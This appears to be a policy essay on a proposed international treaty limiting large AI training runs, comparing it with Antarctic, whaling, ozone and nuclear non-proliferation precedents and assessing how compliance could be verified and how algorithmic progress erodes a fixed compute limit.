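A seabed mining company wants other countries to recognise its exclusive right to a site, and most countries accept only the International Seabed Authority's permits. An AI company already owns or rents its data centre under national law, so an international body would have nothing to withhold from it unless the treaty also controlled chips. Data centres are also harder to inspect than Antarctic stations because they may contain valuable commercial and military secrets.

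Training runs take place on national territory, which also makes some enforcement easier. On the high seas, normally only the country where a ship is registered can enforce the rules, and the owner can register it somewhere else. A government can send officials to a data centre in its own country, so if it wants to obey a treaty, it has more power over an AI company than over a distant whaling fleet.

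Unmined minerals stay where they are, and a protected whale population usually grows. A limit on AI training is harder to maintain than a ban on mining because training methods keep improving and knowledge of them spreads. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) discusses a study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies had obtained key ideas from the American atomic bomb project despite its tight security. Ord expects leaks to keep rival AI developers close behind the leader too. In the 1970s the US government also tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

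Another difference is that no agreement on a shared domain required governments to give up a profitable, fast-growing industry. Antarctica had no mining industry, and whaling was in decline by 1982, whereas companies already sell access to the AI models they train.

A trained model can also cross a border much more easily than ore or whale meat. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes two bytes to store. The whole model is then 2 terabytes, small enough for a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, sending it would take

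(2×10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ (10^9 bits per second) = 16,000 seconds,

or about four and a half hours. Illegally mined ore needs a ship, a processing plant and a buyer, which gives governments several chances to stop it. With a model, the best chance comes before training is finished, because running a copy takes far less computing power than training the original.

Two other differences are smaller than they look. Private firms carry out the largest training runs, but private firms also want to mine the seabed. Computation has many harmless uses, but a treaty could leave most of them alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the most advanced chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. However, companies also use these chips to run existing models, so an inspector who finds a large data centre still has to learn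 what it is being used for. A later section discusses whether inspectors could do this.

### What does carry over

In several of these cases, a few capable states could agree among themselves and bring in others later. Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty, and the Arctic fishing agreement began with five. Large training runs depend on a similarly small group of countries and companies. But countries outside such a group may suspect its members of keeping the benefits for themselves. Developing states promoted the common heritage principle in the 1970s because they feared that only rich countries would have the technology to mine the seabed and the Moon, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Re-emergence of Common Heritage of Humankind*. Countries with few AI chips could make a similar complaint about a treaty that froze the present distribution of computing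 power.

The harm also crosses borders in both cases. The Soviet Union's hidden whale catches damaged stocks that other countries hunted or wanted to protect. A dangerous model could harm people far from the country that allowed it, so other governments have a legitimate interest in how companies train models there.

States can act before they have full evidence, as they did when they closed the central Arctic Ocean to commercial fishing. But they would probably have wanted more evidence if they had already had fleets there.

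The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims may be the most useful provision to copy. It let rivals cooperate without settling who owned the land. The United States and China disagree about American export controls on chips and about the status of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips. A treaty on training could say that joining it neither supports nor weakens either side's position in these disputes. But the treaty could not preserve a technological lead in the same way. Australia's Antarctic claim is as strong now as it was in 1959, but if a country stopped training its best models, its lead would shrink as others learned.

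According to Musto (2019), in *Antarctic arms control as past precedent*, American officials at first treated the ban on military activity in Antarctica as a special case for an isolated continent. Some soon saw that it might be useful elsewhere. Later agreements took broad inspiration from it, but differences between regions limited how much detail they could copy. An AI treaty would probably borrow just as loosely.

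### If the shared domain is the risk

Supporters of the comparison can reply that states share the risk wherever the training takes place. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that the most important dangers threaten all of humanity, including countries that develop no AI. Polluting gases from a factory in one country likewise spread over others.

In economic terms, safety from a global catastrophe is a public good. Everyone benefits from it, including those who do nothing to provide it, so each country is tempted to let others hold back while it carries on. Suppose a training run would earn its home country $10 billion but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage worldwide. The expected damage is

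$100 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $100 billion.

Suppose a training run would bring its home country $10 billion and cause an expected $100 billion in damage worldwide. If that country would suffer 4% of the damage, it expects to lose $4 billion and come out $6 billion ahead, although the world as a whole expects a net loss of $90 billion. If it would suffer 25%, it expects to lose $25 billion and would be better off stopping its own company, even without a treaty.

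These figures are invented, but they suggest that the largest countries have the most reason to restrain themselves, provided they believe the risk estimate. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, the expected damage would be only $1 billion, and the run would be worth doing for the world as a whole. Although a treaty can deal with the temptation to free-ride, it cannot settle a disagreement about the size of the risk.

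The reply is a good reason for states to treat training as a common concern, but it does not show that a data centre is like the seabed. It suggests that treaties on dangerous activities inside states are a better model.

### What made the Montreal Protocol work

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and many other products. Wherever they are released, they damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production and use of CFCs and tightened those limits over time. The treaty gets credit for preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

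The economist Scott Barrett thinks an effective treaty on this kind of problem has to attract nearly every important country, make its members comply and require substantial cuts. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), he argues that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did none of these. After the United States refused to ratify it, Canada and Japan demanded easier terms, and other countries had to weaken the treaty to keep them in.

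The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem partly through trade. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They also had to discourage sales of the technology for making these chemicals. Each country that joined shrank the market left to non-members, so staying out became more costly. The rules also discouraged leakage, the economists' term for factories moving to countries without limits.

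Under a useful exception in Article 4, members may trade with a country that has not joined if they find that it obeys the limits and reports its data. An AI treaty could offer chips on similar terms to a government that is willing to follow the rules but does not want to sign.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 succeeded partly because a fairly small number of chemical companies, led by DuPont, made most of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes. Developing countries also received money, technology and more time to comply. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also credits clear scientific consensus, but this overstates how much scientists knew at the time. They had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier but had not yet confirmed its cause. Still, they could measure the hole, which nobody can do with the risk from a future AI model.

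Some economists doubt that the Montreal Protocol changed much, because they think states sign treaties that require only what they would have done anyway. If they were right, the protocol would be weaker evidence that a treaty can make states give up something they want. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect.

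A treaty on AI training would lack several of these advantages:

- **Substitutes.** A company could sell specialised systems or better services based on existing models. But if customers or armies want a model because it is more capable than any other, no harmless product can replace it.
- **Time.** *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* contrasts the slow, roughly steady loss of ozone with the exponential growth of AI. Governments agreed on research and cooperation in 1985 and on limits two years later. The paper would reverse that order for AI, limiting training first and working out the conditions for relaxing the limit afterwards.
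- **Detection.** Instruments that sample the air later picked up unexpected emissions of a banned CFC, and scientists traced much of them to eastern China. A training run releases nothing so distinctive.
- **Leverage.** Trade restrictions work best on a country that needs the members more than they need it. Other countries would struggle to cut off the United States, whose companies design most AI chips. Barrett himself warns that countries may not believe threats of severe trade restrictions.

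### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam's presidency concludes* (2026). It covers a technology with both civilian and military uses, and inspectors check compliance inside states. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider the NPT and the ban on chemical weapons the strongest precedents for binding AI rules backed by inspections.

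The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty places unequal obligations on its members. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep them, but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

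The IAEA carries out the inspections, known as safeguards, which work rather like an audit. A state declares its nuclear material, and each facility records what comes in and goes out. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, and use cameras and seals to detect anything moved between visits. For highly enriched uranium, the agency is especially concerned about any quantity containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, because that might be enough for a bomb.

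The treaty also restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to countries without safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses this as the model for a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, which would limit non-members' access to the most advanced AI chips.

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium. Both require an expensive facility and specialised equipment, and both can serve harmless or dangerous purposes. The supply of chips may be easier to control than the supply of nuclear equipment. A single company dominates some steps in making AI chips, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods that supplier countries monitor has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

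The comparison with uranium is weaker in other respects. Power stations mostly use uranium containing less than 5% uranium-235, while bombs usually need about 90%. The laws of physics set this gap, so better engineering cannot turn ordinary reactor fuel directly into a bomb. There is no similar gap between a safe number of FLOP and a dangerous one, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs to reach a given capability. Inspectors can also identify uranium partly by its radioactivity, but chips emit no such signal. A thief who steals a model's parameters needs only enough chips to run it, whereas using a stolen bomb design still requires nuclear material.

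The NPT's unequal bargain may matter most for a treaty on training. The NPT mainly requires countries without nuclear weapons not to build them. The countries that already had them kept them, and nine states owned a total of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). A ban on large training runs would instead require the countries that lead in AI to stop the training they do best.

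An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to one of the studies that Hatz reviews. The same study argues that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. By that reasoning, the United States and China might agree to keep frontier AI from other countries well before they agreed to stop developing it themselves.

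India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, though many members do not recognise this, and later tested a bomb. Four failures in more than fifty years is a better record than many people expected in the 1960s. But four could be too many for a technology that might cause a global catastrophe the first time someone misused it or lost control of it.

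The treaty is also under strain. A review conference in May 2026 ended without agreement, as the previous two had. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that members were deadlocked over Iran. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) reported that they were still divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The NPT still remains in force, and its inspections do not depend on agreement at these conferences.

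Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found frequent criticism of an "IAEA for AI". Critics point to the speed of AI development, the role of private companies and the lack of an event like the bombing of Hiroshima that could unite governments. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it helps people see which nuclear policies would fail for AI. That seems right, as long as nobody treats the IAEA's existence as evidence that a similar agency would work for AI.

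### Which precedent fits which part of the problem

| | Antarctic and seabed minerals | Whales | CFCs | Nuclear material | Large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the activity takes place | Outside any accepted national territory | Mostly on the high seas | Inside states | Inside states | Inside states |
| Value when states set limits | Unproven | An industry in decline | Large, with substitutes on the way | High, for both energy and weapons | Large and growing |
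| What happens if people stop | The minerals stay put | Stocks usually recover | The ozone layer slowly recovers | Most of the material remains | Methods may still improve and spread |
| Military value | Low | None | Low | Very high | Possibly very high |
| What a country loses by staying out | Seabed permits that most countries recognise | Very little | Trade in the chemicals | Much nuclear trade | Chips, if the main suppliers join |

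The Montreal Protocol is the best model for dealing with countries that stay out, and the NPT for inspecting facilities inside states. Neither made the strongest military powers stop developing something they thought might decide a war, but some arms agreements come closer. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and guns of future warships, and ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their current and future defences against each other's missiles. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Both treaties dealt with large military equipment that was easier to observe than a training run, but they show that rivals have sometimes given up a possible advantage for years.

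The comparison with minerals and whales is most useful for designing the rules of a treaty. Vetoes, automatic renewals and clauses that set a dispute aside work in much the same way whatever the subject. The comparison is a poor basis for predicting whether states would accept a limit on training, because they had much less to lose in Antarctica or the Arctic. It is also not evidence that such a treaty would fail. Seabed negotiators have spent decades arguing partly about how to share the income from minerals that belong to everyone, whereas a treaty on training could let each country keep its own AI income.

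## Whether compliance with a training limit could be checked

An inspector at a nuclear plant can measure uranium, but the computers in a data centre look much the same whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Treaty supporters think this matters less than it seems, because a large run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes the site easier to find. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), who helped draft the MIRI treaty, compared the power use of a site with 50,000 AI chips to that of a medium-sized or large town. Opponents doubt that finding the site would help much. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) predicted "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control AI, because outsiders would have to look inside the systems and governments would refuse to let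 them.

The supporters are mostly right that large sites can be found and new chips counted. The opponents' doubts are more serious about small sites and about how the chips are being used.

### What inspectors would need to know

Inspectors would have to establish where the chips are, what the declared ones are running, and whether anyone has a large undeclared stock. All three checks would have to work, because a state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest one.

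*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, recommends an approach called compute accounting. The owner of a data centre declares the work its chips have done, and inspectors check that this work accounts for nearly all the computing the chips could have done. Any computing left unaccounted for must be too little for a forbidden training run.

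Suppose a data centre has 50,000 H100 chips, each performing 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. In 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) it could perform

50,000 × (4×10^14) × (2.6×10^6) ≈ 5×10^25 FLOP.

If inspectors could account for 98% of the roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP that a site can perform in a month, the other 2% would still be about 10^24 FLOP, as much as the MIRI draft allows for a whole training run. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, the same site would need at least 19 months to exceed it, even if it did nothing else. Enforcing a low limit therefore requires much more precise accounting than enforcing a high one.

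Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they do not claim that their methods would work for a limit as low as MIRI's. Five thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 1.6×10^25 FLOP, some 16 times the MIRI limit. Baker and colleagues also warn that methods based on sampling and estimates may not distinguish a small violation from measurement error.

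### Why new chips are easy to count

Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so inspectors would need to watch only a few places. TSMC also joins most of the processors to memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. This step, called advanced packaging, is another bottleneck because no other company can match TSMC's scale and quality. The packaged chips go into servers, which are installed in data centres.

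*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024; reissued by MIRI in June 2025) puts the number of factories making the most advanced chips at fewer than 20. In a later talk, Scher suggested that only about three make the main processors for AI chips, though he called this speculative. Either number is small enough that inspectors could realistically monitor every factory. They could record each chip's serial number as it left the factory and update a register whenever the chip changed hands. The register would show how many chips each manufacturer produced and who its customers were, but it would contain no information about anyone's models.

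Tracking of chips could begin before anyone had settled how to monitor their use. It would become harder if more countries learned to make advanced chips, as China is trying to do. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that some monitoring technology could take as long to develop as chip manufacturing stays concentrated in a few countries.

Existing chips are a bigger problem because nobody tracked them from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them. It placed 15% in particular buildings, but it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

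Governments could account for more chips than outside researchers can, because they could demand sales records. The AI Futures Project expects them to account for 98.5% of chips under Plan A. The remaining 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips. If they all matched an H100 and somebody gathered them in one place, they could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about seven weeks. But they would draw about 300 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide, so the more realistic worry is that somebody would spread them across smaller sites.

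### How small a data centre can satellites find?

Satellites can find big data centres without the host country's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or other machinery unusual for an ordinary building of its size. One automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test set but missed all four below that level.

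Smaller sites are hard to identify by their cooling, because they use the same kinds as offices and hotels. Electricity records are of limited help, because many businesses use power steadily day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, some far larger than 10 megawatts. Even if power use shows that a building is full of computers, it doesn't show whether they are training AI. Ansari found no published study of how often a check based on power use would raise a false alarm.

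Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers could find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100s if the owners did not try to hide them. If the owners did, sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go undetected, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

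Satellites might give adequate warning under a limit of 10^27 FLOP but very little under the MIRI limit of 10^24. Ten thousand H100s would reach the MIRI limit in three days but would need about eight years to reach the higher one. Supporters of a low limit therefore have to rely mainly on tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart accept this, and think a secret data centre would probably be too easy to hide for a treaty to depend on finding it.

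Undeclared chips would be hardest to find in the treaty's first years. Tracking new chips would gradually reduce the problem, since a hidden site could not lawfully replace or add to its hardware.

### What are the declared chips doing?

As a first step, each country would list its data centres and chips, and inspectors would visit to check a random sample. If 500 of a site's 50,000 chips were missing, inspectors who checked 300 serial numbers at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Cameras and guards could then ensure that chips weren't moved between visits. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed it. The method needs many inspectors, and they could confirm that the chips are present but not what they are computing.

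**Chips that report on themselves.** A chip could prove roughly where it is by replying to coded messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300,000 kilometres a second. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip, the chip can be at most

(300,000 km/s × 0.01 s) ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

from that server, and replies to other servers narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method works only if nobody can copy the secret key with which a chip identifies itself. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that chips secure enough to resist a powerful government were at least two years away. About 17 months later, in April 2026, Ansari's review still placed the most secure version among the technologies that need more research.

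A chip could also count its own operations, which is what a limit in FLOP requires. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying the reading. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure version and another four years to get it into enough data centres. On those figures, a secure version would be in wide use five and a half to eight years after work began.

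Inspectors could instead attach equipment to the chips that exist today. Sensors would measure power use and network taps would record data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare both with the work the owner had declared. In one set of experiments, software identified AI training correctly 95% of the time from measurements such as power use and network traffic. But nobody in those experiments was trying to mislead the software, and Ansari found no systematic tests in which someone was.

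*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world instead of monitoring each chip. As its title suggests, the two sides would not need to trust the same processor. The method would provide raw evidence for later checks, but it does not address undeclared chips.

Chips exchange much more data when training a large model than when running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore hinder training, while still allowing finished models to run, by dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to code. Ansari is more doubtful because researchers are finding ways to train models with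 less communication between chips.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating part of it. During training, a developer can save copies of the model's parameters at regular intervals. An inspector picks one of these copies at random, repeats the next stretch of training with the declared data and code, and checks that the result matches the next copy. Repeating a small sample of these stretches can give good evidence that the whole declared run took place. To tell whether the site also did other training, inspectors would still need to know how much computing it could have done in total.

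Re-running a developer's work to check it requires the model, its data and its code, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. The usual proposal is to do this on a small computing cluster that both sides have examined and trust not to leak. Nobody has yet built one that rival governments accept, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order".

A large secret project needs engineers, and some of them might reveal it. Inspectors could interview staff, and a treaty could protect and reward anyone who reported a violation. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the result depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. Both methods would probably work less well in a closed society.

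| Method | Could governments use it now? | What a state would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | Partly; a full register needs more work | Production and customers |
| Site inspections | Yes | The layout of the site and anything inspectors notice |
| Satellites | Yes, for large sites | Little that rivals cannot already see |
| Location signals from chips | A basic version soon; a secure one needs research | The approximate position of each chip |
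| Counters inside chips | No | The amount of computation, and possibly its nature |
| Sensors and network taps | Not reliably against a determined cheat | Patterns of use; taps could also expose models and data |
| Re-running work | No; it needs a trusted cluster | Models, data and code, but only inside that cluster |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Whatever the employees know |

The methods available now mostly show where chips are, and most methods for determining what the chips are being used for need more work. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as counters inside chips and cryptographic proof of training, were among the least developed.

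Baker and colleagues are more hopeful because they combine methods. They describe six layers of verification. One is inside the chips, two use devices beside them, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each complete layer could in theory verify compliance by itself, so a failure in one would not ruin the system. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts, and say they found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But the system is still only a proposal, and they say states could probably get round the three technical layers until there is much more research and testing.

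If inspectors cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, they can require the owner to switch it off, as the MIRI draft does. This fallback is crude, but it needs no new technology, since it is easy to check that a computer has no power. It answers much of the claim that nobody can inspect computation. However, it would be very expensive, because companies earn money by running existing models on the same chips. Governments would therefore have a strong reason to pay for a better way to verify what chips are doing.

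### What the existing proposals leave out

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals to see which parts of the problem each covers. Four are plans for an agreement: the MIRI draft, Al Ramiah and colleagues' pause button, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and others. The other four are verification studies by Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart.

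They sorted the measures in these proposals into 34 types. Fifteen are meant to stop misuse of chips already under supervision, 11 to keep new chips from escaping supervision, and eight to find hidden chips. The table shows how many types each proposal includes.

| Proposal | Supervised chips (of 15) | New chips (of 11) | Hidden chips (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 6 | 4 | 0 |
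| *Keep the Future Human* | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Wasil and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Harack and colleagues | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Baker and colleagues | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Scher and Thiergart | 11 | 6 | 7 |

A proposal that lists more verification methods is not necessarily better, and a proposal may omit a method because it focuses on another subject. It is more worrying that two of the four proposed agreements contain no method for finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work.

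The comparison covers only whether the methods are technically possible, not how the United States and China would check each other's inspectors or whether either country would let the other in.

### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that two rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to hold back than by racing to arm. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they seldom agree, because a state could let its rival inspect everything. Coe and Vaynman think states refuse because inspections reveal more than whether they are obeying the agreement. An inspector who enters a military base to look for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

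They set this out in a model with two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches it. Leaving aside the lower value people place on future benefits, the first state will keep to an agreement if

[p + m(1 − p)] × S ≥ (p × G) − c.

Here p is the chance that secret arming succeeds within a given period, and m is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the first state can receive under the agreement for complying, which it loses if the other state detects the attempt. G is what it would gain from the new weapons, and c is the cost of trying to build them.

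As an invented example, suppose S is 20, G is 100 and c is 1. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring has to catch at least 39% of attempts. If the chance is 20%, monitoring has to catch 94%. Suppose also that inspections able to catch more than 60% of attempts would reveal so much that the watching state would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. In the first case, the two states can agree on inspections that catch between 39% and 60% of attempts. In the second, no inspections can catch enough attempts without making attack the better choice, so an agreement is impossible even if both states would prefer it to an arms race.

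The historical evidence fits the argument fairly well. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections in the 1990s, even though it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits on arms without them. The great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count from outside the shipyards. The three sets of rivalries that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the problem was common in important cases, but it doesn't show that the problem caused every failure.

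Vaynman and Volpe, who compared 24 military technologies, argue that compliance is harder to check when a technology's military version looks like its civilian one, and when a country uses the technology so widely that inspectors would learn about much else besides. Nuclear technology has only the first feature, which helps explain why states accept inspections of reactors. Drones and cyber weapons have both, and states have reached almost no agreements on such technologies. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into this group. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of trying to limit what they possess, though they admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

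Their first point is weaker for a limit on training. They were writing about agreements on military AI, where inspectors would have to tell an army's system from a company's. A limit on the size of training runs would apply to both, so inspectors would only need to tell large training runs from other uses of the chips. That is still difficult, but it doesn't require finding out what a model is for. The second point remains serious, because a data centre may hold a company's customer data, its unreleased models and perhaps work for the armed forces.

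Coe and Vaynman expect less resistance to inspections of privately owned sites with few other secrets than to inspections of military bases. It helps that most large training runs now take place in commercial data centres, though this would help less if governments took over the most advanced projects. Some of the difficulty may also be political. Vaynman has since argued that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*.

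### Designs that reveal less

Older agreements reduced the risk of inspectors learning secrets by limiting where they could go or how long inspections could continue. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors could count weapons only at named ports of entry. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections in their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, but only for a set period. Inspectors of AI chips could work under similar rules, for example by checking serial numbers in server halls without entering researchers' offices.

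Several of the new methods would let inspectors learn whether a site had obeyed the rules and very little else. The trusted cluster for re-running work would report only whether the results matched. A secure processor sealed in a case with each AI chip could disclose similarly little. It would check the chip's activity against the declared work and disable the chip if anyone opened the case. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

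These designs still require countries to trust the monitoring equipment. China might suspect that an American-made monitor was secretly copying its models, and the United States would have the same fear about a Chinese one. Both would therefore want to examine the design and test samples before installation, and Baker and colleagues favour designs that anyone can inspect. If monitors could also disable chips, whoever controlled them could shut down a rival's AI industry. Requiring several governments to approve any shutdown would reduce that risk, though Ansari says nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

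Ansari recommends holding monitoring equipment to the standard that nuclear inspectors use, under which it can be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence that somebody will later find. A government might be able to alter a few monitors in a specialised laboratory without leaving a trace, but altering thousands that way would be much harder. The standard therefore seems reasonable for large training runs, which need thousands of chips. It would be less reassuring if a few hundred chips were enough for a dangerous run.

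### A trial that could settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts that an experiment could establish. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes, and for expert teams to try to defeat the verification methods before any treaty depends on them. Governments could run such a trial without agreeing to limit training. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, so a trial might start there.

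The main test would use a working data centre with several thousand chips, monitored by people from a country that its owner does not trust. The site would do its normal work for several months. It would also carry out training runs above an agreed limit, on dates known only to a referee, and leave them out of its declarations. The monitors would have to identify when these runs took place. If they caught 29 out of 29, the referee could be about 95% confident that they would catch at least nine in ten under the same conditions. The referee would also count false alarms, because the system would not last long if monitors accused honest companies every month.

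A second team would receive everything the monitors had collected and try to learn the owner's secrets from it. This would directly test Coe and Vaynman's argument. If the monitors caught nearly every hidden run and the second team learned nothing useful about the models, it would be hard to argue that inspecting computation must endanger the country that allows it. If the monitors succeeded only by collecting data that revealed the models' secrets, the opponents would be right about the methods available so far.

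Finding undeclared chips would need a separate test. One country could have inspectors try to locate every AI chip it had imported or made, then publish how many were missing. Other governments could search for real data centres of different sizes whose locations only a referee knew. The results would show how small a site they could reliably find. Negotiators could then set the training limit high enough that any site too small to find would take years to reach it.

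## How long a training limit would hold, and how it would end

A training limit could stop working even if inspectors caught every forbidden run. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, so a run just below the limit produces a better model each year. If companies keep buying chips during a pause, a state that cheats can catch up with its rivals faster, which leaves them less time to respond. Governments would eventually have to decide whether to raise the limit, with little guidance from past treaties.

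### How better methods weaken a fixed limit

Researchers call these savings in computation algorithmic progress, although better training data may account for much of it. The usual measure is how far the computation needed for a given capability falls in a year. Suppose it falls threefold each year. After three years it has fallen by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and a run of 10^24 FLOP does what

27 × 10^24 = 2.7×10^25 FLOP

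did at the start. That is slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which covered only pre-training and stopped at models from 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates, including Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold.

Some newer estimates are much higher. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher measured how quickly the minimum computation needed to reach various scores on a combined set of tests fell among models released from 2023 to 2025. The typical rate was 16-fold or nearly 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged the results. He forecast a 20-fold drop for the following year. If that rate held for three years, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000. A run of 10^24 FLOP could then do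 what had taken 8×10^27 FLOP at the start, which is 16 times the size of the Grok 4 run.

Ho has also raised his estimate. His best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is tenfold a year once post-training is included.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Who suggests it | What 10^24 FLOP would match after three years | Time until 10^24 FLOP matched the Grok 4 run |
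|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and others in 2024 | 2.7×10^25 FLOP | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10^27 FLOP | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI, as a forecast | 8×10^27 FLOP | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, as its highest average | 2×10^29 FLOP | 1.5 years |

None of these rates is reliable. Ho thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 2-fold to 50-fold, and Scher's range is 2-fold to 200-fold. Scher's results for individual scores varied from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, partly because some depended on only two or three models. Commenters on the full post pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to do well on the tests, and that reasoning models move some of the computation from training to use. But even Scher's main critic thought 3-fold was too low.

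The higher figures also measure how quickly developers catch up with capabilities that others have already reached. The first company to reach a capability proves that it is possible, and others can train smaller models on its model's output, a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability and took about 3% as much computation to train. Under a ban, nobody could lawfully build larger models for others to copy. A limit would therefore probably hold longer against new capabilities than against those that existed when it began.

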